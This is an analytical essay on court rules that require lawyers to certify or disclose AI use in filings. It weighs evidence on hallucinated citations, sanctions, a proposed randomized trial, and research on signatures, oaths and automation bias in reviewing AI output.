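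In April 2026, the plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked Judge Wang to drop her AI order from his case. He argued that the order compelled him to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and denied him due process and equal protection. He also argued that it intruded on work product, the private preparation for a lawsuit that the law generally shields from opponents, and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang rejected all of these arguments in a single sentence as "without merit."

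*No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, gives the reasoning that her ruling left out. Courts already require many statements in briefs, including word counts, proof that the other side received a copy, and the names of those who paid for an outside group's brief. They also forbid many kinds of statements, such as personal insults. Judges don't generally test these rules against the First Amendment, and the post calls a requirement to disclose AI use "eminently permissible."

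This answers the free-speech objection convincingly, but it doesn't address work product, which Grossman and colleagues had also raised. A statement that someone has checked the citations reveals almost nothing about how a lawyer prepared the case. Orders that require the name of the tool, the passages it drafted or the prompts used reveal more, so a lawyer might have a stronger work-product objection to them. *Hessert* is one trial judge's ruling on her own order, so it doesn't bind other judges.

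### New York, Pennsylvania and the Tenth Circuit

Courts were still choosing different rules in late 2026. New York's courts issued a guide in October under which lawyers need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and record that they did so, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). The lawyer thus keeps a record of the check instead of certifying it to the court. In a dispute, this record could be more informative than a signature because it can show what the lawyer looked up. It could also become defensive paperwork if lawyers fill it in without looking anything up. In November, Pennsylvania was considering whether to require lawyers and other filers to verify AI-generated citations, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026).

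The most ambitious new rule is from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, Kansas and four other states. Lawyers and self-represented litigants will have to certify that a human has verified the cited authorities and quotations, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* reports (Henderson, 2026). No other federal appeals court has such a rule. The Tenth Circuit opened its proposed rules for comment on September 18 and published the final version on November 20, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules*. The changes take effect on January 1, 2027.

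Filers must confirm that the cases they cite exist and support their arguments, according to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news agency's account of the rule and of Reuters reporting. The rule also forbids filing for an improper purpose such as delay, and requires support in the record for statements of fact. These requirements closely resemble Rule 11, but that rule governs the federal trial courts, not the appeals courts. Grossman and colleagues' central objection therefore applies less directly here, although appellate lawyers had other duties of accuracy.

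The penalties include treating the affected argument as waived, striking the document, dismissing the appeal and making the filer pay some of the opponent's legal fees. The court can penalize the lawyer, the client or both, with or without a request from the other side. Losing an argument or a whole appeal would often harm a client far more than the fines that federal judges have usually imposed under Rule 11. The court could also end up punishing a client for a lawyer's failure to check.

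The Tenth Circuit made its proposal after the Fifth Circuit had retreated from its own, and received only a few comments. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, partly accepted the argument that certification is redundant. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, he said lawyers were already obliged to check their filings, but the court kept receiving AI-assisted papers from people who hadn't. Those breaches show that the existing duty was not enough, but they don't show that certification would make the people who ignored it check their filings.

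Accounts differ on which filings the rule covers. Henderson describes a requirement for filings that use AI, like the one in the September proposal, while РАПСИ describes a human check of documents generally and adds that AI remains permitted. If only AI-assisted filings need the certificate, a lawyer can avoid it by not disclosing the use of AI, and the court will have no certificate from the filer it most needs one from.

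## Have AI certificates reduced false citations?

Many people who are supposed to sign AI certificates don't, so the certificates can't make them check their work. Canada's Federal Court has required a signed declaration with any document that contains AI-generated content since December 2023.

### Three or four declarations

*Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reports that the court had received two declarations by November 2024, one in English and one in French. It expected about 24,000 cases that year. In May the court had promised that judges would not hold a declaration against the person who made it, and in November it posted videos in which two judges explained the requirement. These steps did little to raise the year's total. CBA National's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'* reports that Chief Justice Paul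 Crampton said "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had declared the use of AI, which is about one in 8,000.

Crampton thought that people either weren't using AI, didn't know about the requirement or were deliberately ignoring it. Lack of use can't explain much of why there were so few declarations. If AI had helped to write only 1% of the filings, the court should have received about 280. In October 2025 Crampton said that declarations were still very rare, although more than half the room at legal conferences would raise their hands when asked who used AI (Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). Some of those lawyers may never have used it for a court paper, but it is hard to believe that this was true of nearly all of them.

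Many of the undeclared filings may have been sound. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases and then reads every one must still make a declaration. The court wants the other side to examine declared filings more closely, so even a careful lawyer has a reason not to declare. Not declaring is also fairly safe unless a citation turns out to be fake. In June 2025 the court ordered a lawyer to pay $100 in costs personally for failing to declare AI use, the first time it had made such an order. It had discovered the AI use because two citations in his argument were fabricated. Crampton warned of larger amounts and contempt proceedings if lawyers kept "thumbing their noses" at the requirement.

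### Three papers without a certificate

Ontario has required a certificate in every factum since 2024. The certificate is about checking, so a careful lawyer has no reason to leave it out. Yet it was missing in three cases where judges found invented material in a factum.

In *Ko v. Li*, decided in May 2025, Toronto lawyer Jisuh Lee had filed a factum citing nonexistent cases. Lee said that her staff had prepared it partly with ChatGPT and that she had not verified the cases. Justice Myers wrote that the rules committee had created the certificate to remind lawyers to check, and that by leaving it out Lee "may have sidestepped the process" designed to prevent this error. McCarthy Tétrault's *AI Legal Ethics* (2025) reprints much of his decision. Myers dropped the contempt proceedings on condition that Lee take further training and not bill her client for the work. Hull & Hull's *Real Authorities,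 Inaccurate Quotations* reports that Lee later admitted being untruthful to the court during those proceedings, and that Myers referred a new contempt case to Ontario's Attorney General.

The lawyer in *RSR Road Surface Recycling v. Bonnechere Excavating* (2026) quoted a passage that nobody could find in the case he cited. He admitted checking that some of his cases existed without reading them. *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts* (Cook, 2026) reports that the judge found he had deliberately left out the certificate, and that the judge did not rely on his factum. In *Kapahi*, also in 2026, Myers found seven invented passages attributed to real cases. The lawyer blamed carelessness and denied using AI. Myers pointed out that if this was true, the lawyer must have made up the quotations himself. Myers did not decide whether AI was involved, because he had not heard full argument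 on it, and sent the matter to the Law Society, which regulates Ontario's lawyers.

One explanation for this pattern is that the certificate prompts lawyers to check. Those who reach it realize they haven't looked up their cases, and either do so or leave the certificate out. On this view, Lee would have caught the fake cases if she had stopped to sign. The other explanation is that lawyers who are too careless to read their cases also don't keep up with the rules, so they skip both the check and the certificate. Making them sign would then produce false certificates and no extra checking.

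The omission in *Bonnechere* was deliberate, which doesn't fit either explanation well. A lawyer who knows he hasn't read his cases may be unwilling to sign a false statement but still willing to file the paper. In that case, the certificate requirement kept him from signing a false statement but didn't get him to check his cases.

Three cases can't settle the matter, particularly without data on how often sound factums lack the certificate. Suppose one in ten did, and omissions were unrelated to errors. The chance that three faulty factums would all lack it would then be one in 1,000. If half of all factums lacked it, the chance would be one in eight. These three also aren't a random sample, because judges and legal commentators have one more reason to write about a faulty factum when its certificate is missing.

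The certificate might not have prevented two of the three errors anyway. In *Bonnechere* and *Kapahi*, the lawyers invented or copied false quotations and attributed them to real cases. Someone who had confirmed only that each case existed could have signed with a fairly clear conscience. This kind of error is becoming more important. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February opinion in which the Fifth Circuit said the AI problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law.

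### Where are the false certificates?

If careless American lawyers were signing AI certificates without checking, judges would probably catch some of them, but there seems to be no well-known US case in which a signed AI certificate proved false. Lawyers' ordinary signatures on court filings prove false fairly often. In January 2026, for example, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described a motion signed by two lawyers in which the judge found eight citations that were inaccurately quoted, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not support the argument.

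But few American judges require an AI certificate. In late 2025 about 40 judges outside the bankruptcy courts had orders on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy judges step up sanctions on attorneys misusing AI*, or about 2.5% of the more than 1,600 federal trial and magistrate judges. Courts across the country reported 524 cases of AI errors in 2025, and about two-thirds of such cases are federal. If these judges had received an average share, they would have seen about nine cases, three or four of them from lawyers. Some of their orders require only disclosure. So even if certificates had no effect, there would have been very few false ones to find.

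### Rising totals and falling quarters

The count of 524 comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in court. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and leaves out most cases where an opponent only alleged it. He finds the decisions through referrals, searches and automated extraction.

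As of July 27, 2026, the database listed 11 US cases from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from 2026, according to Langham (2026) in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*. Langham concluded that the errors were accelerating, but four months later Charlotin said that they were declining. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives Charlotin's worldwide figures for 2026, from which the monthly averages can be calculated.

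| Period in 2026 | Cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 154 |
| April to June | 435 | 145 |
| July to September | 376 | 125 |
| October 1 to about November 23 | 117 | 66 |

Langham and Charlotin can both be right. Of Charlotin's 2,334 cases, 1,390 are from 2026 and 944 are from earlier years. At least 48 of those 944 date from 2023 and 2024, so 2025 averaged at most about 75 cases a month. The monthly number therefore roughly doubled between 2025 and early 2026 and then began to fall, though a comparison of whole years shows only the rise.

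The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because Charlotin adds many decisions weeks or months after judges issue them. In late January 2026 the database listed 50 decisions dated from January 9 to January 23, or 3.3 a day. The later count for the whole quarter works out to 5.1 a day. If those two weeks were typical of the quarter, late additions raised the number by about half. Raising the October and November figure of 66 cases a month by the same proportion gives about 100, which would still be a decline from 125, but a much smaller one.

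Courts also issue their decisions some time after the filings. In *Mata*, Castel ruled almost four months after LoDuca filed the fake citations. Decisions from early 2026 therefore reflect how people used AI in late 2025, and the database can't yet show how they used it this autumn.

Other counts support the general scale of Charlotin's. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in June 2026, when Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached warnings about hallucinated citations to 889 and 797 decisions. But all three counts include only errors that a judge noticed and wrote about. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) adds that Charlotin's collection methods are not fully documented, and advises caution about small numerical details.

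The mix of filers in US cases hardly changed between 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. The share who were self-represented litigants went from 58.8% to 60.6%, and the share who were lawyers from 39.7% to 38.3%. Most of the others were judges or expert witnesses. Lawyers appear less often in the United Kingdom, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors, since nobody knows how many filings each group produced with AI.

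Lawyers' share of the US cases fell by only about 1.4 percentage points. If the threat of losing a license had made lawyers much more careful, their share should have fallen more, because self-represented people have no license to lose. This is weak evidence against a large effect on lawyers, because they may also have been adopting AI faster and the figures end before most of the decline.

### Better models or more careful people?

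Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Henderson reports that he also mentions greater awareness of hallucinations. Both explanations are plausible, but their effects had to outweigh the growing use of AI. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubles while the chance of an error in each one halves, the number of faulty filings stays the same. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI for at least one work purpose.

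The count also depends on how many false citations people notice and report. After *Mata*, judges and opponents had a reason to look up suspicious citations, so part of the jump between 2024 and 2025 may consist of errors that nobody would have noticed earlier. Charlotin's database also attracted press coverage and referrals from its first months. More false citations may now go uncounted, because a judge who has seen several may strike the next one in a footnote or ignore it, and a false quotation from a real case takes longer to find than a case that doesn't exist.

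The best evidence on the models themselves comes from *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton. They gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT, then checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. The early GPT-4o models hallucinated much less than the GPT-3.5 models, but the improvement did not last. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, invented or garbled 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant increase.

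Drafts from the eight models contained about ten citations each. At an error rate of 6.57%, such a draft would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one error if errors occurred independently. Errors probably cluster in drafts on obscure subjects, so the real chance would be lower. But Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cited more cases, and less famous ones, which gives the person checking more work.

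This result makes it hard to credit better free models for any decline among filings written in 2025. It doesn't rule out improvement from the newer models OpenAI has since released, which could affect 2026 filings, or from the paid tools that many lawyers use. Paid tools also make mistakes. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI legal research products. Those rates are not comparable with the Princeton figure, because the article judged whole answers, which can cite real cases but describe them wrongly. In one California case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer cited a nonexistent criminal case that he said had come from Bloomberg Law, a professional research service. The judge found the error inadvertent and denied sanctions.

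Self-represented litigants depend more on free models than lawyers do. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford called it "a scandal" that free or cheap AI tools had failed so many people who couldn't afford a lawyer (quoted in Willison, 2025). If paid tools had improved much more than free ones, lawyers' share of the cases should again have dropped noticeably, but by July it had not.

Certificates could have played only a small part in the American trend. If the 40 or so judges with AI orders had eliminated every false citation in their courtrooms, the federal count would have fallen by about 2.5%. Charlotin's worldwide count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. Florida's statewide rule took effect in mid-June, when the decline had already begun. The trend is therefore almost no evidence for or against certificates, since they might work very well where judges require them without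 noticeably changing the total.

### Have sanctions deterred lawyers?

Far more filers are subject to sanctions than to certificate requirements. Rodriguez, a professor of legal writing, lists 50 federal rulings from June 2023 to November 2025 on whether to sanction lawyers under Rule 11 for AI errors. One dates from 2023, six from 2024 and the rest from 2025. Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 43 of the 50 and used other powers in two more. At least 27 of the sanctions included a fine, and at least eight made the lawyer pay some of the other side's fees or costs. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500.

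The judge raised the issue in all 50 cases, whereas judges started only 67 of the 1,264 disputes in the Federal Judicial Center's study of the late 1980s. One likely reason for the change is the safe harbor, which makes an opponent wait before filing a motion for sanctions. An opponent who finds a fake case can avoid the wait by pointing it out in the next brief, at no extra cost.

The table makes sanctions look more certain than they are, because Rodriguez leaves out cases that ended with only a warning. Langham's sanction rates for all US filers are much lower. Judges imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025 (19%) and 58 of the 668 from 2026 (9%). The most common range in both years was $1,000 to $5,000, and four sanctions in 2025 and two in 2026 exceeded $50,000. The share of cases with a monetary sanction fell by about half, although Langham describes a continuing crackdown.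 Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a sanction, and judges often only warn people without lawyers. But even if every monetary sanction had fallen on a lawyer, the share of lawyers paying would have dropped from 47% to 23%.

The usual sanctions are also similar in dollar amount to the median awards of the late 1980s, when a dollar bought more than twice as much. A lawyer's conduct after being caught can reduce the amount further. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* lists prompt admission and remorse among the factors courts consider, along with the number of fabrications and whether the lawyer kept filing them after a warning.

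Some judges have used publicity as well as fines, as Castel did in *Mata*. A judge in Georgia sent his sanctions order to the chief judge of every federal trial court in the state. One in Florida made a lawyer attach the order to any complaint he filed in that district for the next two years.

Rodriguez concludes that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and several judges agree. One wrote in May 2025 that earlier penalties had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent." The evidence is that the number of false citation cases kept growing after *Mata*, even though that case was widely publicized. Rodriguez proposes heavier and quicker sanctions.

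The growing number shows that deterrence is incomplete, but sanctions may still have some effect, because nobody knows how many fake citations lawyers would have filed without them. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings in one year, and 2% of these contain a fake citation. The next year they use it for 100,000 filings, and 0.5% contain one. The number of faulty filings has risen from 200 to 500, while the risk in each AI-assisted filing has fallen by three-quarters. We still couldn't tell from these figures how much of that fall, if any, was due to fear of sanctions.

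Similarly, the decline in 2026 doesn't prove that sanctions have started to work, particularly since judges were fining a smaller share of the people they caught. In *Ko v. Li*, Myers believed that the publicity around Lee's case had already deterred other lawyers, but less than a year later he was reading the invented quotations in *Kapahi*. Like a rising count, that one case doesn't show that deterrence failed, because lawyers who read about Lee and then checked their citations wouldn't have come before him for false ones.

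Researchers could learn more by following individual lawyers. Judges react very differently to the same error, as Kassin's experiment showed and as the range from warnings to five-figure payments suggests. Where courts assign cases at random, luck partly determines whether a lawyer who files a fake citation is fined or only warned. Researchers could compare the later filings of lawyers who drew strict judges with those of lawyers who drew lenient ones. This would show whether a sanction changes the behavior of the lawyer who receives it, but not whether it deters others.

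### A study that could answer the question

Courts could test certificates in a similar way. Many federal courts already assign cases to judges at random, so the cases given to judges who require certificates should resemble those given to other judges in the same court. Researchers would look up every citation in every brief from both groups and compare the share of briefs that contained a false one.

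A fair test of certificates would have to check all the briefs by the same method, rather than rely on the errors judges notice. Judges who require certificates because they worry about hallucinations probably also look up more citations, so a count of reported errors could make the certificates seem to cause them. Large-scale checks are possible. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 2025 alone produced at least 146,932 hallucinated citations, only a fraction of which journals and preprint sites had caught. Software can already find most nonexistent legal cases, and people who didn't know which group a brief came from could confirm the citations it flagged.

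The researchers should also compare everyone who was required to sign with everyone who wasn't, regardless of who actually signed. If they looked only at signed papers, they would repeat the problem with the Ontario cases. Careful lawyers would be more likely to sign, so the researchers would mistake the effect of the lawyers' care for an effect of the certificate.

Judges differ even when cases are randomly assigned to them. Lawyers may check more carefully before a judge known to be strict, whatever that judge's standing orders require. Some judges also adopt certificates because they have just dealt with fake citations. In May 2025, Law360 found two more federal judges with certificate requirements, while the errors continued. A better experiment would have each participating judge require the certificate in a randomly chosen half of their cases. It would probably understate the benefit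 somewhat, because lawyers who get into the habit of checking for one case may also check in others.

The study would have to be large because false citations are rare. Let p₁ be the share of filings with a false citation when there is no certificate, and p₂ the share when there is one. The number of filings needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

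Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if certificates make no difference. Using 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If one filing in 1,000 is faulty and certificates halve the rate, p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0005, and the term in square brackets is about 0.0015. Dividing that term by 0.0005 squared gives about 5,995, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 47,000 filings in each group. The researchers would expect to find about 47 faulty filings in the group without certificates and 24 in the group with them.

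| Faulty filings without certificates | Reduction from certificates | Filings needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Half | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | A quarter | 220,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Half | 471,000 |

These numbers are correct only if each filing is independent of the others, but a lawyer who files one unchecked brief will probably file more in the same case. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of filings in a case and ρ measures how alike they are. With ten filings per case and a ρ of 0.05, the study would need about 68,000 filings per group. Assigning the certificate judge by judge would require an even larger sample, since one judge's docket might contain a thousand of the filings. Even with a ρ of 0.002, each group would need about 141,000.

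The basic version, with 94,000 filings in total, is feasible. Liu and colleagues note that federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, so the researchers would need about one filing for every seven pending cases. At 20 citations per filing, they would have to look up about 1.9 million citations, less than 2% of the number Yin checked.

Nobody knows whether one in 1,000 is the right starting rate. Courts reported roughly one federal AI case in 2025 for every 1,800 civil cases pending, but a single lawsuit produces many filings, and some errors go unnoticed. A pilot study of a few thousand filings could first give a rough estimate. The longer the full study is delayed, the larger it will have to be, because errors will become rarer as AI models improve.

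The Tenth Circuit's certificate allows an easier comparison. Researchers could check briefs filed there before and after January 1, 2027, and briefs from the same months in appeals courts without a certificate. If false citations fell by 30% in the other courts and 60% in the Tenth Circuit, better models alone probably wouldn't explain the difference. But one appeals court probably receives too few briefs in a year to detect a drop from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, so researchers would have to wait several years or combine its data with data from other courts that adopt the same rule.

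## Does signing make a reviewer more careful?

Testing certificates in the courts could show whether they reduce false citations, but if they didn't, the test wouldn't explain why. The signers might have lied about checking, or checked and missed the errors. Psychologists have studied both problems, though seldom together and hardly ever among lawyers.

### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed them first. Most forms put the signature at the bottom, so people sign after deciding what to report. Shu's group thought that signing first would make people think about honesty before they decided.

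*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) describes the three experiments behind this claim. In the first, 101 students solved puzzles for money, reported their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form, and collected whatever they claimed. One third of them signed at the top, one third at the bottom, and one third not at all. The declaration began, "I declare that I carefully examined this return," but the researchers measured lying, not care. Signing first reduced the reported scores by 1.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals ordinarily differ), which is a very large effect for such a small change to a form. A second experiment with 60 students found an effect half as large. In the third experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed first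 reported driving about 2,400 more miles, or 10%, than those who signed last. This looked like greater honesty, because higher mileage usually means a higher premium.

The result became famous, and governments tried to apply it. Then Kristal and two others failed to find the effect in five new experiments. They invited the 2012 team to join them for a sixth, which repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people. The difference between signing first and signing last was 0.04 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. Across all six experiments, with 5,794 participants, where people signed made no detectable difference. Kristal and colleagues also noticed that, before the insurance experiment began, the customers who signed first already had odometer readings about 15,000 miles lower than the others. Random assignment would almost never produce such a large gap in a sample that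 size.

In August 2021 three behavioral scientists who write the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The reported mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000, with none higher, unlike those of real drivers. The journal PNAS retracted the 2012 paper the next month.

The retraction leaves no good evidence that courts should move the signature to the top of a brief. It doesn't show that signing is useless, because the replications mostly compared one signature position with another. Kristal and colleagues warned against concluding that signing has no effect. They knew of only two experiments that compared signing at the bottom with not signing, the retracted puzzle experiment and one of their own, and neither found a difference.

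*Collective Honesty?* compared a signature at the top with no signature. Nine of the 23 people who didn't sign exaggerated their puzzle scores, as did two of the 20 who signed. If signing had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence, because one more exaggerator among the signers would have raised that figure to about 10%.

### Promises that worked

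A much larger experiment gives better evidence that a written promise can affect honesty. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online game about tax. As Young (2025) describes in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, players earned money by completing tasks, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount in tax. They could underreport their income without being punished, and about a quarter did. Almost a third of those who underreported declared no income at all.

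Most players made one of 21 honesty oaths before declaring, while a control group made none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no clear effect. According to Young, players who made the most effective oath withheld 11.6% of the tax they owed, compared with 21% in the control group.

The most effective oath had players promise to report their income from the task honestly. Some others that worked described honesty as all or nothing, or named a specific consequence of cheating, such as less money for the Red Cross. Most of the oaths that failed were general statements about character or society, such as "I am an honest person." Young reports the researchers' explanation that a specific promise makes it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves.

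A lawyer who has skimmed a brief can sign that they took their professional duties seriously without feeling dishonest, but would find it harder to sign "I opened every case cited in this brief" after opening none of them. The experts who helped choose the oaths failed to predict which would work best, so a court that words its certificate by intuition might easily pick an ineffective one.

How people made the promise mattered less. Typing out the oath worked better than ticking a box for only two oaths, including the best one. Oaths made just before the declaration worked slightly better than those made before the tasks.

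Players made their promise once, to strangers, in a game, whereas a busy litigator may sign several papers a week, and repetition could weaken the effect. The effect may also be smaller in other settings. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports only a small overall benefit across seven experiments.

### Honest but wrong

Players in the tax game knew how much they had earned, so the oath only had to stop them from lying about it. But an honest lawyer reviewing an AI-written brief may not know that a cited case is fake, and has to look it up to find out.

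An oath can still help indirectly. The lawyer knows whether they looked up the cases, so someone who is reluctant to lie about that may look them up before signing. But this helps only if the check can find the error. If c is the share of signers who actually check, and d is the chance that a check finds a given error, signers will catch c × d of the errors.

Suppose a certificate raises c from 60% to 80%. For citations to nonexistent cases, d might be 95%, so the share of errors caught would rise from 57% to 76%. For a subtle flaw in the argument, d might be 25%, so the same improvement in honesty would raise the share only from 15% to 20%.

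The figure of 25% is realistic for difficult material. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They randomly asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others to remain anonymous. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The two groups asked to sign averaged 1.7 and 1.8, and the unsigned groups averaged 2.1 and 1.9. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, and there was no evidence that signing helped.

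This trial comes closer than the tax game to a test of signed review, because the reviewers had to find errors they didn't know about. But signing only identified them to the paper's authors. The reviewers didn't certify that they had checked anything in particular, and they faced no penalty for missing a flaw.

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled the results of randomized trials in which journals revealed reviewers' names. Named reviewers wrote slightly better reports, by 0.14 standard deviations, but didn't spend measurably more time on them. If scores followed a bell curve, the average named report would be better than about 56% of anonymous ones. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes an analysis of one publisher's journals in which signed reports were 15% longer. Reviewers there chose whether to sign,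 though, so the more diligent ones may have been more willing to.

Naming reviewers also made them more lenient. In the pooled trials, named reviewers had 44% lower odds of recommending rejection, perhaps because they didn't want to offend authors who would know their names. A lawyer checking a chatbot's work has no one to offend, but a junior lawyer who has to certify a senior partner's AI-assisted draft might well keep quiet about a doubt.

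### Expecting to explain yourself

Signing could make reviewers more careful by making them expect to answer for their work. Psychologists call this expectation "accountability", and its effects depend on whom people must answer to and when they learn that they must.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their views to an audience whose opinions they didn't know often engaged in "preemptive self-criticism," looking for objections the audience might raise and paying particular attention to evidence that didn't fit. But they had to learn that they were accountable before they saw the evidence. People who learn this after making up their minds tend to defend what they have already decided, or, as Tetlock put it in an interview published by Government Executive (2017), to "hunker down and raise the defenses."

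Psych Safety's *Accountability* explains that the audience matters in Tetlock's theory because people generally want the approval of those they answer to. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can simply say it. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* gives another of Tetlock's conditions, that people must believe the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock adds that the audience should care how people reached a judgment, not only which judgment they reached, and should have a legitimate reason to ask. Without these conditions, accountability can backfire, and Hall (2015) cites the same review for the finding that it can amplify biases as well as reduce them.

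Courts meet some of these conditions. A judge has the right to ask how a lawyer checked a citation, cares whether the case is real and can look it up. But the lawyer also answers to a client who wants to win, and perhaps to a partner who wants the brief filed quickly, and the lawyer knows what both want. Litigation also involves a lot of self-interest and strong emotion. According to City Ethics, the writer Jonathan Haidt pointed out that Tetlock's experiments left these out, and doubted that people would think as openly when they needed a particular answer.

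Much also depends on what the signer must answer for. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) distinguishes between judging intelligence analysts by how they reach their conclusions and by whether those conclusions are right. Lawyers answer for their process under Rule 11, and Judge Wang's certificate in Colorado makes them answer for being right as well. Judging people on their process should encourage careful thought, but courts usually ask about the process only after someone has found a mistake.

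Once people have signed, they have a position to defend. LoDuca and Business Guides were each challenged after signing, which gave them an unusually clear warning that they were accountable, yet each submitted another unreliable signed statement.

### Accountability in a flight simulator

The best-known experiment on accountability and automation bias is about 25 years old. It grew out of 1990s research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and others on how pilots use automated aids.

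Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes one of their earlier experiments. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six.

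Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Unlike Schwartz in *Mata*, these students expected errors, but they still didn't look for them. On average they guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was really 94% reliable.

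In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites this as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research has examined accountability when people work with automation.

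This is encouraging for certificates, within limits. The participants knew they were accountable before the task began, as Tetlock's theory requires. They could also check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen. Looking up a case in a database is fairly similar, but deciding whether a twenty-page opinion supports an argument is much harder. The aid in these experiments also gave short instructions, whereas a modern AI system writes fluent arguments that can persuade the reader.

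### Checking AI output

In more recent experiments, reviewers have often missed errors in AI output, or in output they thought came from AI. In the largest of these, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures supposedly extracted by AI against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors.

Also in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem in each faulty draft, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

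*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Reviewers | Planted error | Share they got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | Garbled or invented figure | 18% |
| Online workers | Real figure from the wrong year or category | 23% |
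| Online workers | Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 69% |
| Physicians (PcMED Project) | Factual error or harmful omission | 67% |
| Very experienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Wrong mammogram category | 55% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong mammogram category | 80% |

The radiologists got only about 18% to 20% of mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was right, so the wrong suggestions caused most of their mistakes. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

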